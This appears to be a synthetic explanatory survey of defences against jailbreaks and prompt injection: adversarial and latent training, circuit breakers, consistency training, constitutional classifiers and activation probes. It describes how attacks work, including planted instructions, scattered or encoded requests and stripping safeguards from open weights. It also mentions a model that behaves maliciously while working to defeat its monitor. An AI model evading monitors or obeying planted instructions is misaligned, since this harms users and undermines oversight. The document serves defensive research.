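# Choosing between adversarial training, test-time monitors and model internals to make language models robust

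## The three defences and how they are judged

A large language model learns from an enormous body of writing to produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and some of what it learns could help people do serious harm. Developers therefore train their models further to refuse certain requests, but people keep finding wordings and situations in which a model does what it normally refuses to do. Researchers call a model robust to the extent that it keeps behaving safely on hostile or unusual inputs. To make a model more robust, developers can train the model itself to resist such inputs, attach a monitor that checks its inputs and outputs while it runs, or use the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer.

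### One request and where to stop it

*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) studies how to stop a chatbot from helping users build a bomb, on the reasoning that preventing one narrow behaviour should be easier than preventing everything a usage policy forbids. The study counted an answer as harmful only if it gave actionable details that went well beyond Wikipedia.

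The model converts each token in the request into a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer recomputes that list using the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training. The model uses the last layer's output to choose the next token, and it repeats the process until the reply is complete.

Adversarial training changes a model's weights before people use it. Wang and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 3,725 known attacks mixed with harmless requests, so that it would refuse the attacks and answer the rest. A test-time monitor leaves the model unchanged and uses a second model to read the question, the answer or both. If the second model flags the exchange, the user gets a refusal instead of the answer. The third defence examines the model's activations, assuming that a request about bombs, for example, produces a recognisable pattern however the user words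 it.

These options can overlap, though people often present them as rivals. "Training" and "monitor" describe when a defence acts, either before release or while the model is serving users (test time). "Internals" describes what the defence works with. Surveys of the field also have trouble separating timing from technique. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) sorts defences by both and notes that the two overlap. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts them by stage, from training through input checks to output checks, so methods that inspect the model's internals share a stage with methods that steer its choice of words.

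The two questions together give four combinations. In adversarial training on text, as in the GPT-3.5 experiment, the developer collects inputs that make a model fail and trains it to handle them safely. A text classifier also works on text, but at test time. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two such classifiers at Anthropic, using examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier reads the user's message and the other reads the reply as it appears.

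A probe is a far smaller classifier that takes the model's activations as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in its Gemini models. The remaining approach is to train the model with a loss, the quantity that training reduces, computed on its activations. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses a loss that is high when the model's activations on harmful replies still resemble those of the original model. Training pushes the two apart, while a second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original ones. The finished model needs no extra computation when it runs.

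| | Works with text | Works with activations |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts during training** | Adversarial training on text (Wang and colleagues) | Loss on activations (Zou and colleagues) |
| **Acts at test time** | Text classifier (Sharma and colleagues) | Probe (Kramár and colleagues) |

Some methods belong in more than one cell. Latent adversarial training is both adversarial training and a model-internals method, because it looks for changes to the activations that make a model misbehave and trains the model to withstand them. The Anthropic text classifiers were trained partly on automatically generated attacks, so these monitors were themselves adversarially trained. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a successor that belongs in both test-time cells. A probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier, and the final score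 is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

Not every developer can use all four options in the grid. The survey *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates defenders who see only a model's inputs and outputs from those who can retrain it or watch its internals. A company that rents someone else's model over the internet is in the first group, so the text classifier is the only one of the four it can use.

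### Where the harm comes from

OpenAI's Operator, released in early 2025, controls a web browser on a user's behalf. The *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts the product's risks by which party "might be misaligned": the user, the website or the model. This scheme also works well for language models in general.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. The bomb request becomes a jailbreak once the user starts disguising it. Jailbreaks mostly put people other than the user at risk.

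In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. The user is usually the victim. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists leaking private data, deleting files and sending unauthorised emails among the typical aims. NIST also counts some instructions typed by users as prompt injection and calls the planted ones "indirect", whereas Nasr and colleagues use the term only for attacks that turn the system against its user.

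A model can also do harm without an attacker. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 ordinary tasks and found 13 errors, five of them severe or hard to reverse, such as an email to the wrong recipient. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* considers a worse case than such mistakes, in which a model behaves maliciously and also works to defeat its monitor, so the monitor fails in exactly the episodes where it matters.

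The source of the harm affects where a defence can detect it. In a jailbreak, the hostile material is in the user's own messages. In a prompt injection, it is in the pages the model reads, and the user's messages are harmless. An unprompted error involves no hostile input for an input check to detect, so only the model's output, actions or activations could reveal it. A good result against jailbreaks is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a defence will work against the other two problems.

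### What the attacker can see and change

Robustness is always relative to a particular attacker, and Nasr and colleagues consider three levels of attacker access. An attacker with the weights can observe the model's activations and calculate how any change to the input would alter them. An attacker with access to scores can only send inputs, but sees both the output and the probabilities behind it. An attacker with the least access sees only the final text or verdict, as an ordinary chatbot user does.

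Scores help an attacker tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and Xu and colleagues credit this feedback with making automated searches efficient. Wang and colleagues gave their attackers scores from every part of the system and the developers' instructions to the models, but not the weights. They reasoned that a defence that survives such an attacker would probably survive real ones, who usually have less information. One of their automated searches could not run against Anthropic's Claude models because those models do not provide the scores it needs, so the blank in the results table is not evidence that Claude would have resisted the attack.

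What attackers know about the defence is separate from what access they have to the model. Sharma and colleagues described their system's architecture to the people they paid to attack it, and for most of the programme let them resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power, as is standard in computer security. Attacks developed against a particular defence succeed far more often than fixed lists of old attacks, so reports of robustness need to state what the attackers knew.

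An attacker can download a model whose weights are public, modify it, and run it without a monitor. Evidence about monitors therefore applies only to models that a developer hosts and controls. Defences in the weights are copied with the model, but further training can remove them. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) reports that researchers spent $200 to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 while preserving its general abilities.

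### The measures

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful behaviour. The rate depends heavily on who judges whether an answer is harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that "harmful" has no formal definition and that researchers commonly use another language model as the judge. A defence that uses the same model as its filter scores perfectly, because it blocks every answer the judge would classify as harmful. Wang and colleagues graded answers by hand for this reason.

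The definition of a successful attack can differ even within one paper. In the human tests of Sharma and colleagues, an attack succeeded if the answer earned at least half the marks of an unguarded model's answer. In their automated tests, the answer had to cover a quarter of the topics in the unguarded model's answer, including at least two harmful ones. A 5% success rate in one study therefore can't be compared with 5% in another without checking how each defined success.

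The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a defence wrongly flags or refuses, and it depends on which harmless requests are tested. Sharma and colleagues' improved classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, the subject the classifiers guarded. Training also produces false positives. OpenAI tuned Operator to be especially cautious, and on the company's standard test it wrongly refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

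Added compute is the extra computation a defence requires. Retraining requires it once per model and afterwards adds little or nothing per request, as Xu and colleagues observe, whereas a monitor adds compute to every exchange. The improved Anthropic classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the guarded model. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the compute, while their probes need less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor because they use activations the guarded model has already produced.

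The success rate per attempt can also understate the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Some studies therefore measure how much effort it takes to break a defence. Cunningham and colleagues asked testers for a single strategy to extract answers to eight forbidden questions, and counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a strategy worked on more than five. They then divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries.

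Testers broke a large text classifier that checked all traffic twice in 226,000 queries. They broke a cheaper cascade, in which a small classifier passes suspicious cases to a bigger one, five times in 569,000. The rates are almost identical, at about 0.009 breaks per thousand queries, but testers took less time on average to break the cascade (33 hours). With so few breaks, neither measure shows with much confidence which system is more robust. The hours are also uncertain. For the earlier programme, Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

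### Why the false positive rate has to be fixed

An attack success rate is almost no use to a developer on its own. As Rando and colleagues point out, a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. When Sharma and colleagues put a prototype through human testing, no participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A company could deploy the later version, with its 0.38-point increase in refusals, but the participants had not attacked that version, and its good results come from automated tests.

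The trade-off arises because a monitor typically gives each exchange a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless exchanges, so a developer can make either the detection rate or the false-alarm rate look excellent by letting the other get worse. To compare monitors fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set the main thresholds so that each monitor would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then tested the monitors on attacks.

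Wang and colleagues lowered each classifier's threshold until it blocked every successful jailbreak, then measured the share of harmless requests it refused. They called the defence broken if that share exceeded 5%. The test is so strict that missing one of 321 old jailbreaks gave their own classifier a score of 100% harmless requests refused, because it answers only yes or no and has no threshold to lower.

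A trained model has no such dial either. To see the trade-off for adversarial training, Wang and colleagues had to train three versions of GPT-3.5, with attacks making up 11%, 15% and 16% of the data. The versions trained on more attack data resisted attacks better but also refused more harmless requests. Matching a trained model to a monitor's false positive rate can mean retraining it several times, so comparing defences across the rows of the grid takes more work than comparing them within the bottom row.

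### When harm is rare

Even a monitor with a low false positive rate will raise mostly false alarms if harmful exchanges are rare enough. Suppose ten in a million exchanges are harmful, a proportion chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful exchanges and has a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag nine harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones.

- Harmful exchanges flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
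- Harmless exchanges flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only nine of roughly 1,009 flags are correct, which is less than 1%. Better detection hardly helps, since a monitor that caught all ten would still produce only ten correct flags in 1,010. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave nine correct flags in about 109. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could raise only about nine false alarms per million exchanges.

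How much false flags matter depends on what a flag triggers. If it blocks one reply, a thousand users per million exchanges are mildly annoyed. If it suspends an account or calls in a human reviewer, the reviewer reads about 112 conversations for each harmful one. A cascade eases the problem because an early flag only sends the exchange to a second check. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their combined system on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges onward and the full system flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals.

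For the same reason, precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be much lower in service than on a test set. OpenAI reports that Operator's monitor for prompt injections caught 99% of the 77 attempts in a test, at 90% precision. On ordinary browsing, it flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or 0.34%. If one real screen in 100,000 carried an injection, precision would fall to about 0.3% at that rate of false flags. False flags also affect a larger share of tasks than of screens. If they occurred independently, the monitor would interrupt about 15% of harmless 50-screen tasks at least once.

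## Training a model to resist attack

Developers commonly use two methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model sample requests with the answers they want, including refusals, and adjust its weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the original model to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

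Refusals learned this way are most reliable on requests that resemble the training examples. Xu and colleagues think multi-message attacks work partly because most safety training data consists of short, single-turn exchanges. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues note in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) that a model may refuse a request and then comply once the user translates it or changes its tense. Adversarial training means finding failures like these and training the model on them.

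### The min-max problem

Researchers first developed adversarial training for image classifiers. They write it as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a request, *y* is the response the developer wants, θ stands for the model's weights, and δ is a change to the request, chosen from a permitted set Δ. The loss *L* is high when the model is unlikely to give *y*. The inner problem (the maximum) is to find the permitted change that raises the loss most for each request. The outer problem (the minimum) is to adjust the weights to reduce the average loss over all requests, changed in this way.

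Suppose a request has three permitted rewordings, with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 3. Training on rewordings picked at random would reduce the average loss, which starts at 1.2. Adversarial training would use only the third rewording, because its loss is the highest, until another rewording had a higher loss.

Hu and colleagues distinguish two sources of error in adversarial training. The search for attacks may miss the worst change to a given request, and the training set covers only a small part of what people could ask. They argue that research has concentrated on the search and neglected the training set's coverage. That would explain why a model can withstand an elaborate computer-generated attack but fail when a request is translated into another language.

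The inner search also takes a lot of computation when the input is text. A gradient calculation shows which small change to an image raises the loss fastest, but words can't change by tiny amounts, so a search over text has to try many replacements. Some researchers avoid this by instead changing the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the model.

### One round of training

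Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used a very simple version of the method. They worked at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and trained language models as classifiers, for example to tell spam from legitimate email. They began with a classifier already trained on 20,000 ordinary examples and then repeated these steps:

1. Run an automated attack on some of the training examples, using the model as it currently stands, and add 200 attacked examples to a growing pool.
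2. Assemble 1,000 examples, with up to 800 from the pool and the rest unattacked. Once the pool is larger than that, favour recent attacks and those with the highest loss.
3. Train the model on the 1,000 examples and save a copy for testing.
4. Lengthen the search and start again. Over a full run the search grew from 8 steps to 64, because a search of fixed length stopped finding failures.

Gleave (2024), one of the study's authors, explained in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* that the unattacked examples keep the model from forgetting its original task. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size.

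### A fixed list or a new search each round

Many developers skip the inner search and train on attacks they already have, as Wang and colleagues did with their bomb-making jailbreaks. Using a fixed list takes little compute, and people can check the list by hand. But its attacks worked on the models people were attacking when they compiled it, and the trained model may have different weaknesses.

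In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites a request to make it harder to handle safely. As defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate model judges the exchange, and its judgment is used to train both roles. Some of the original requests are harmless. The attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of these, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

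The paper proves that if this game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. In the proof, a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores below zero. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker would always send it, and the defender would gain by refusing instead. But the judging model determines what counts as safe, and the paper acknowledges that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

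The experiments support searching for attacks during training. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, its attacks converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. Training both together produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning. The resulting defenders were also more robust across 14 safety benchmarks than models trained on static attacks. Among models that had already had safety training, attack success fell by 95% in the best case.

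### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training keeps the min-max form but changes the model's activations instead of its input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide a model into lower layers *f*, which turn the input into activations, and upper layers *g*, which turn those activations into an output:

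$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Ordinary adversarial training would add the change to the input of *f*, giving *f(xᵢ + δᵢ)*. The limit ε bounds the size of the change. Without it, the search could replace the request's activations with anything.

Casper and colleagues wanted to protect against failures that nobody finds before release, rather than against attackers who can edit activations. A model can receive an enormous number of different texts, but its middle layers compress them into a smaller set of more abstract features. The researchers therefore expected some failures to be easier to trigger by changing activations than by finding the right text. The search can also reach activations that no text produces, which makes the training stricter than real use requires. The protection is still limited, because a disguised request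 may move the activations by more than ε.

Latent training's results were much stronger for images than for text. Each method's score was the area under its curve of robustness against ordinary accuracy. For an image classifier facing 18 kinds of attack it had not trained on, latent training improved that area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier that looked for descriptions of injuries, its advantage over embedding-space training was 1.1%. The experiments did not include jailbreaks, and the method was sensitive to the choice of layer.

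Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied a more targeted version to jailbreaks. They searched for changes in four layers that made a particular harmful answer more likely, then trained the model to refuse despite those changes. On Meta's Llama 2 7B, latent training matched or beat R2D2, an adversarial training method that searches over text, on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

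They also trained the newer Llama 3 8B. The table gives attack success rates, followed by two measures of usefulness.

| Llama 3 8B | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts refined by another language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-guided search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
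| Many examples plus gradient-guided search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The last column combines two kinds of adversarial training, and the study reports no Llama 3 run with embedding attacks alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the latent part. The absolute rates may also be too high. The authors checked by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the "successful" attacks had not worked. They also found prompts of their own that could still jailbreak the trained model.

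### Circuit breakers

The circuit breaker method, also from 2024, does not use the inner search. Zou and colleagues argue that attackers can disguise a request in endless ways, but that the activations behind a harmful answer do not depend on the disguise. If so, developers would need to cover the kinds of harmful output rather than every possible input.

Training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, mostly without the requests that led to them, because a request might trigger the model's existing refusal before any harmful activations appeared. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse well, examples of refusals. Each set has its own loss:

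$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{orig}}, h_{\text{new}})\big) \qquad L_{\text{ordinary}} = \|h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{new}}\|$$

*h* stands for a model's activations on a given text, before and after training. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first loss stops pushing them apart once they reach a right angle. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and ends with both losses weighted equally. When the trained model starts a harmful answer, its activations turn away from their usual direction and the answer breaks down.

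Across ten test conditions, the average attack success rate on Mistral 7B was 76.7% for the original model, 31.7% for a version trained with R2D2 and 9.8% with circuit breakers. On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers reduced the rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. The R2D2 model had gone through a different fine-tuning process, so the Mistral comparison does not isolate the effect of the defences. When circuit breakers were trained on one category of harm and tested on another, protection depended largely on how similar the two categories were.

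Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against the method for attackers who can alter embeddings, which ordinary users cannot do. By 2026 researchers were using both latent adversarial training and circuit breakers as baselines. Hu and colleagues kept the inner search over embeddings but changed the requests it starts from. They used a type of language model that can take a harmful answer and generate requests likely to produce it. For each harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 candidate requests and trained on the 16 most effective. They report substantially better robustness than either 2024 method.

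Hu and colleagues also prove that if the loss never exceeds *M*, and the distance between the probability distributions of generated and real requests is at most ε on average, then the risk measured in training is within 2*M*ε of the real risk. This bound is useful only if ε is small, and nobody can measure ε directly. It also concerns average requests, so it doesn't rule out failures on the rare ones an attacker can look for.

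### Whether scale favours the attacker or the defender

Larger models are better at most tasks, so they might also become robust without special effort. In the FAR.AI study, published in full in 2025, Howe and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They relied mainly on six classification tasks, where an attack succeeds if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so nobody has to judge what counts as harmful.

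Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes harder to fool. On movie reviews, an attack that fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) evaluates jailbreaks of seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and also finds that size does not predict robustness.

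Adversarial training produced clearer trends. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because they use more on each example. They were also more robust to attacks that differed slightly from those in training. The training attacks all added text at the end of the input. When the attack text was near the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted attacks placed at the beginning.

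The researchers then estimated how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate on a single input, for each amount of computation used in training. On a logarithmic plot, a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's computation doubles the amount the attacker needs. Every slope they measured was below 1, so the attacker gains when both sides double their computation. With an illustrative slope of 0.8, a defender who used ten times as much computation would increase the amount the attacker needs by a factor of only 6.3.

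Gleave had described the relationship as proportional in the earlier talk, but added that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than attack. This gap is less serious than it sounds, because a developer trains the model once, while the attacker's figure is for one input. An attack that works on many requests would remove much of the developer's advantage.

The trend across model sizes gives defenders some hope. For the same spending on training, larger models cost more to attack, and if that continues, attacking a large enough model would eventually cost more than defending it. This prediction extrapolates from small classifiers and a few simple attacks. The defence was also inefficient, and the paper suggests that latent methods might improve the trend. Gleave was less hopeful and pointed out that larger models are also more valuable to exploit.

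### Consistency training

A model that refuses a plain request but answers a disguised one already knows how it should respond. Consistency training teaches it to treat the disguised version like the plain one, so developers don't need to write new answers or run an adversarial search. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of doing this at Google DeepMind. In output consistency training, the model learns to reproduce its own answer to the plain request. In Activation Consistency Training, which they introduced, it learns to reproduce its own activations:

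$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_{\text{new}}(\text{disguised})[\ell,t]-h_{\text{orig}}(\text{plain})[\ell,t]\big\|^2$$

The sums run over the layers ℓ and the tokens *t* that both versions share at the end. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average attack success rate was 5.7% after training to match outputs and 38.1% after training to match activations. The authors had expected the activation method either to be unworkable or to do much better.

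Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, got a different result on five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. For jailbreaks, they trained each model on about 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests, plus 100 harmless instructions. For prompt injection, each pair was the same task with and without a planted instruction. They then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. The table gives the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeded, out of 40 for jailbreaks and eight for injections.

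| | Jailbreak: undefended | Jailbreak: activations | Jailbreak: outputs | Injection: undefended | Injection: activations | Injection: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 37% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | 96% | 59% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | 100% | 63% | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | 100% | 96–100% | 98–100% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | 91% | 50% | 42–43% |

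(A range means the paper gives two figures for that result.) Matching activations did at least as well as training on outputs everywhere except on prompt injection against Phi-4-reasoning. In that case, training on outputs also cut the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%.

The proposed explanation for the reversal is the length of the reasoning. A model trained to match outputs has to imitate hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning. The activation method trains on only about six tokens, just before the reasoning starts, so the model may settle on a refusal before it begins to reason. To test this, the models' reasoning was replaced with reasoning that favoured compliance. Models trained on activations still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained on outputs complied.

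Consistency training copies the model's response to the plain request, whether that response is good or bad. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the requests that the model already handled safely. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites later evidence that the method can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

### What the training costs

Over-refusal is the side effect that users notice first. In the circuit-breaker study, the share of real chat requests that Llama 3 refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, even though its benchmark scores barely changed. Irpan and colleagues tested Gemini on harmless requests that look harmful. It answered 88.3% of them after activation training and 75.5% after output training, but output training stopped far more jailbreaks. Harmless requests of this kind are rare in normal use, and the team trained Gemini without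 the extra examples that developers usually add to prevent over-refusal.

The loss of capability varies a great deal. In Howe and colleagues' classifiers, accuracy on unattacked inputs usually held steady or improved. Losses can be larger in chat models. The R2D2 version of Mistral scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, compared with 7.6 for the original and 7.5 with circuit breakers. Liu and colleagues found that using only safety rewards in their game could make open-ended conversation worse, so they also trained the model on its own ordinary answers.

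Shah and colleagues found that activation training against jailbreaks lowered MMLU scores more than output training did on all five models. The largest drop was on GPT-OSS-20B, from 83.1% to 75.2%. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests that sound suspicious, so the training could have made the models less useful in ways these scores don't show.

Training time depends mostly on the inner search. Sheshadri and colleagues counted passes through the model and found that R2D2 took 6,558 times as much computation as plain refusal training, while their latent method took nine times as much. In practice, R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as the latent method, a smaller gap than in the pass counts.

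Developers may also have to replace their training data whenever they change their rules or release a new model, because the old data teaches outdated policies and a weaker model's answers. Consistency training avoids outdated data by generating fresh answers each time. Irpan and colleagues found mixed evidence that fresh answers matter. Training on old answers did harm when the gowas to stop models from agreeing with users' mistakes, but it did not consistently do harm when the goal was to resist jailbreaks.

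### Whether the protection travels and generalises

The main argument for training is that it builds the defence into the weights. If people can download the model, training is the only one of the three defences that the developer can be sure every unmodified copy has.

Activation training protects much better against a user of the model than against someone who has a copy of it and wants to remove the defence. Shah and colleagues found that the training had shifted Qwen3-8B's activations in roughly a single direction. When they subtracted that direction strongly enough while the model ran, it complied with most jailbreaks again, without any further training. The other models showed the effect less clearly.

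The main argument against adversarial training is that it protects only against attacks like those in the training data. R2D2, for example, trains against one kind of gradient-guided search. In Zou and colleagues' tests, that search succeeded 7.8% of the time against the R2D2 model and 11.2% of the time against circuit breakers. But prompts refined by another language model succeeded 59.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 23.3% against circuit breakers. Casper and colleagues found that adversarial training even made most versions of an image classifier more vulnerable to attacks they had not been trained on.

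Training against one attack can also protect a model against others, contrary to the strongest form of the objection. In the FAR.AI study, it protected models against a longer version of the same attack and against a weaker attack of a different design. Protection seems to weaken as new attacks differ more from those used in training, and Shah and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their jailbreak attacker learned from examples in the same style as the training data and failed almost completely against three of the five models. For prompt injection, nine-tenths of the training attacks were plain insertions, but the attacker learned from a more varied set and succeeded in at least 37% of cases on every model. The two tests also differed in their goals and in the size of the attacker model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

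## Monitors that read text and monitors that read activations

Because a monitor is separate from the model, a developer can update it to handle a new attack without the side effects of retraining the model. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for keeping safety checks out of the main model. The choice between reading text and reading activations makes a very large difference to how much compute a monitor needs, but its effect on what the monitor can detect is less certain.

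### Making a text classifier

Sharma and colleagues call their written rules about permitted and forbidden content a constitution. For chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Listing what is permitted keeps the classifier from treating all chemistry as suspicious. The rules then guide the rest of the process:

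1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. Automated rewriting multiplies the examples. It translates them, paraphrases them, puts them inside known jailbreaks and combines these changes. The label stays the same because the meaning does.
3. A model writes further attacks based on descriptions of known techniques, and the developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text.
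4. The developers fine-tune a language model to label all these examples correctly.
5. They choose the score above which the classifier will block.

Finally, the team tried many pairs of thresholds for its input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. The false positive rate on single-message WildChat requests could not exceed 5%.

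A developer could skip the training, give a general-purpose model the rules and ask it to judge the text. Sharma and colleagues preferred fine-tuning because it lets a smaller model do the job and because they could train that model on the weaknesses they found. Detection improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting. To cover a new danger, the team edits the rules and generates new examples. Like probes, the method still depends on somebody having thought of the danger beforehand.

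### Inputs, outputs and whole exchanges

An input classifier can block a request before the model starts to answer, but it has to predict from the request what the answer would contain. An output classifier checks the answer, which may make no sense on its own if the user and the model are using a code. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block requests that set up such codes. On a sample of queries from their human testing, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

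Cunningham and colleagues later found attacks that got past both classifiers. Some scattered the harmful request among harmless material, and others produced answers that looked innocent unless read with the request. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which first checks the request, then checks the answer together with the request while the model is writing the answer. Scattered requests are easier to detect in the second check because the model often has to reassemble the pieces to answer.

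Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older pair of classifiers over 695,000 queries, about double the rate for the exchange classifier, which they had broken only twice. The exchange classifier also used a larger language model to check outputs, which raised the compute needed for monitoring by about 50%. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model rather than from reading both sides of the exchange.

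### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Chat services show an answer as the model produces it, so a monitor can't wait until the answer is finished. The output classifier built by Sharma and colleagues scores the text after every token to estimate whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the service stops the answer.

The classifier could learn from each token's score separately or from the highest score so far. The highest score matches how the service uses the classifier, since the service doesn't resume an answer after cutting it off. But with the highest score, only one token at a time contributes to learning, which can make training unstable. The team began with separate scores and shifted gradually to the highest score over the first three-quarters of training.

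The software also has to stop an answer once the classifier flags it. During the human tests, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The team discovered that an error in the service had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

### From activations to a score

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

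$$p_t = \sigma(s_t), \qquad s_t = w\cdot h_t + b$$

Here *hₜ* is the activation vector at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but a vector of three is enough for an example. If the vector is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1.5, 0.5, −1) and the constant is −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73.

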